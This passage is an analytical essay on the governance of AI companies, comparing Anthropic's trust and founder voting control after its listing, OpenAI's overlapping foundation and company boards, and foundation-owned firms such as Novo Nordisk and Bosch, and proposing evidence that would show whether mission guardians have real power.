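Investors originally had a way to remove the trustees who guard Anthropic's mission. In 2023 the trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe and said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

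Anthropic did not publish the details. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders therefore could not judge how secure the trustees were. It added that the company and some groups of long-term stockholders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, could enforce the trust agreement. Three years later, loops found no such switch in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

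The stock market listing changed who holds the votes. According to Anthropic, a single Class F share gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. The ordinary shares have the other 49.9 percent. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, hold a class with no general vote. If a change to the trust needs a majority of the general vote or more, outside investors cannot make it unless the founders agree, because

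49.9 percent (all ordinary shares) < 50.1 percent (the founders' share).

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive another special class of stock, which votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers.

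This weakens Fried and Reiter's account of Anthropic, written before the listing. They expected the trustees to be cautious because investors could dismiss them. If the people who can overrule the trustees are now mainly the company's managers and employees, the trust is better protected from outside investors but more dependent on the management it is supposed to supervise. The founders may be more committed to the mission than any investor, but trustees are most useful when the founders are wrong, which the founders are unlikely to recognize at the time.

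The founders' power has limits. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. Once most of the founders have left, the share disappears and directors serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder. The trust would then have more influence on the board than any other party.

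Anthropic's finances put its guardians in an unusually good position, at least for now. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its cash before the listing, plus the roughly $117 billion it kept from the share sales, is more than three times that. The trust could back a costly delay without bankrupting the company within a year. But some later money has conditions. Google still has to provide up to $10 billion on request, and AMD will buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock as Anthropic installs AMD's chips. If Anthropic stopped expanding, it would lose some of this money.

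| | Ben & Jerry's, 2021 | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the guardians? | The guardians | The guardians | The guardians | The trustees |
| What can they block? | Threats to the social mission and brand | Almost anything, in law | Unsafe releases, changes of mission, sale of control | Mostly what their directors vote against |
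| Who can remove them? | Supposedly nobody else | Nobody else, in law | Nobody else, except through legal action | Probably founders and employees together |
| Who pays for next year? | Unilever | Microsoft and other investors | Investors and customers | Customers and cash already raised |

### Do guardians do too little or too much?

Most critics expect guardians to reassure the public but change very little. They argue that guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission, and that founders, investors, business partners and employees with shares may all lose money if guardians insist on it. Giving in to these people one decision at a time is easier than resisting them, which takes effort and makes enemies.

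Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but warn of the opposite danger. A company can tie managers' bonuses to profit because profit is measurable, but it can't write a comparable bonus for benefiting humanity. Guardians therefore have no incentive to pursue the mission well, and no owner can dismiss them for pursuing it badly. They may therefore take drastic action that costs investors a fortune and also sets back the mission.

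Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper covers, but he does not say which conflict or which side called him. One side in a case usually pays its expert, so his role is relevant when the paper describes the Ben & Jerry's arrangement as a "spectacular failure". His role doesn't make the argument wrong, and most of the events it relies on are public.

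A bigger problem is that there are so few cases. Fried and Reiter stress that the only two companies whose investors had no kill switch both suffered "meltdowns". Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before it broke down, and OpenAI's lasted about four and a half years after the company first took investors, which averages to about one breakdown every 13 years. But if breakdowns happen at random at a steady rate, two in 26 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one every four years and one a century, and an investor would treat those as very different risks.

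The sample's small size also depends on how Fried and Reiter define it. When the news agency Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave trustees a special share that let them outvote everyone else to protect its independence. No single owner was supposed to hold more than 15 percent. When the Thomson family's company offered to buy control in 2007, the trustees waived the limit. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that Reuters's future took precedence over its principles, which would mean nothing if the company were too weak to survive. Fried and Reiter could reasonably exclude Reuters, because trustworthy news is usually good for a news agency's profits. But including it would add a clear example of guardians who did too little. Gyllenhammar's reasoning is very close to that of Michels's party leaders.

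The two criticisms are also compatible, and both apply to OpenAI in 2023, where the directors did something drastic and then gave in to employees and a supplier within days. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's also defeated their own purpose, because Unilever was strong enough to reverse their decision. If the guardians had controlled the contracts and trademarks, they might have hurt investors just as badly, but they would have ended the sales. Full insulation, as Fried and Reiter call it, protected the guardians from dismissal but did not give them the practical means to make their decisions last.

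Boards and trustees who can overrule investors do worst when their only effective power is an extreme one. A director who can dismiss the chief executive but cannot delay a product may tolerate a long series of small problems, because none of them justifies a crisis. When the director finally acts, everyone with money at stake has a reason to fight the decision. A power to delay one release for a month would be easier to use, and complying with it would cost the company less.

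A kill switch protects investors from reckless guardians, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes guardians less able to pursue the mission. They do not claim to know whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI, and they allow that the guardians there might get the balance right. But they doubt that guardians at one or two companies would achieve much, because rivals without guardians would take the opportunities those companies gave up.

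### Why foundation-owned companies have it easier

Foundations control many companies in Northern Europe, and some of these companies have thrived for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk but has about 77 percent of the votes. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of the shares and a separate trust has nearly all the votes.

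The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies in Denmark survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60 percent of them survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of other companies. In a 2004 study of companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned ones performed no worse than the rest.

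The difference in survival probably overstates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so weak companies rarely enter the group. A foundation with most of the votes can also refuse any takeover. When an ordinary company accepts a good offer, it disappears from the statistics even if its factories and staff carry on under a new owner.

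Survival and profit are also poor measures of whether a company has kept a mission that conflicts with profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's two purposes are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research and to give grants, which it funds largely from the company's success. Selling more medicine serves both purposes. The Hershey Trust, which controls the American chocolate company, uses its dividends to run a school for children from poor families, so its trustees seldom have to choose between the children and the shareholders. Bosch's guardians, as Fried and Reiter point out, have no ordinary outside investors to override.

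The Novo Nordisk Foundation has used its power. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to an American rival in weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded faster and wider changes to the company's board than the directors would accept. The chair and the six other independent directors left, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over. This changed the board more than anything OpenAI's guardians attempted in 2023, yet the staff did not threaten to resign. But the foundation was trying to make the company more competitive, and an AI company's guardians should not expect the same cooperation if they one day have to make it less competitive.

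One finding about these foundations may still apply to AI companies. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that, among 113 foundation-owned Danish companies, those with more distance between the foundation's board and the company's management performed better. Distance was greater, for instance, when different people sat on the two boards. They measured economic performance, not loyalty to a mission, but they explained the result by saying that distance helps a foundation's board judge the company objectively, which a mission guardian also needs to do.

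### OpenAI's overlapping boards

OpenAI's foundation has little such distance from the company. By September 2026 it had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. One of the nine was Altman, the chief executive whom the foundation's directors may have to overrule. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards fairly recently, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

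The overlap matters most when the foundation has to review something the company's board has approved. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors would be judging their own decision. The two who sit only on the foundation's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, would need four of the others to side with them to win a vote. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors in common, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

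Overlap does help guardians know what is happening. Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Directors who attend the company's meetings and read its papers are harder to surprise, and they can object before a product has a launch date. But a guardian does not need a vote on the company's board to get this information, as Christiano's appointment shows.

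Christiano worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's, where he can watch the directors work but doesn't share responsibility for their decisions.

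He is also on the safety and security committee, which Kolter leads and which can halt a release. The directors lacked this kind of limited, usable power in 2023. Under OpenAI's own rules, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to be willing to overrule that decision. Any members other than Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board.

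Christiano is a more credible critic than most directors. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his view that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He cannot outvote the other directors, but his resignation would embarrass OpenAI, and he can explain technical evidence to directors who might otherwise rely on management. His appointment does not prove that the committee is strong, because companies sometimes appoint critics only to appear to listen to them.

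Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another meltdown, because the foundation still appoints every company director and investors still have no kill switch. They are right about the legal powers, but directors who helped make the company's plans are unlikely to overturn them. The overlap between the two boards therefore probably reduces the risk that directors will intervene too much and increases the risk that they will intervene too little.

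### What would show that guardians have real power

The clearest evidence that boards or trustees can overrule investors would be a decision that management opposed, that cost the company a lot of money, and that still stood a year later. No AI case meets all three conditions. The OpenAI board's 2023 decision met the first two but not the third. The pauses and delays of 2026 cost money, but the companies announced them as their own decisions, so it is unclear whether boards or trustees could have imposed them.

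In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". Outsiders might find it hard to see such a test, because strong and weak guardians alike may never use a veto. When guardians are strong, managers who expect a veto will change or drop the plan first. During Ben & Jerry's two quiet decades, the public could not have told whether the directors were winning or losing most of the arguments.

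Guardians could show whether they have power, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing each year how many releases they reviewed, how many they delayed or changed, for how long, and whether management agreed. A committee that reviewed 40 releases and delayed three, one of them for four months against the chief executive's wishes, would evidently have some power. If a committee approved all 40, it might have had no reason to object, or management might have brought it only finished plans, and its members should be able to explain which.

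Some evidence of whether guardians expect to use their power is available before any conflict. Those who do expect to use it need their own technical staff, a budget that management cannot cut, and the right to talk to employees without going through the chief executive. They would fill an empty board seat within weeks. They would also publish the rules for their own removal, because an engineer deciding whether to bring them a complaint will want to know whether they are likely to be there next month.
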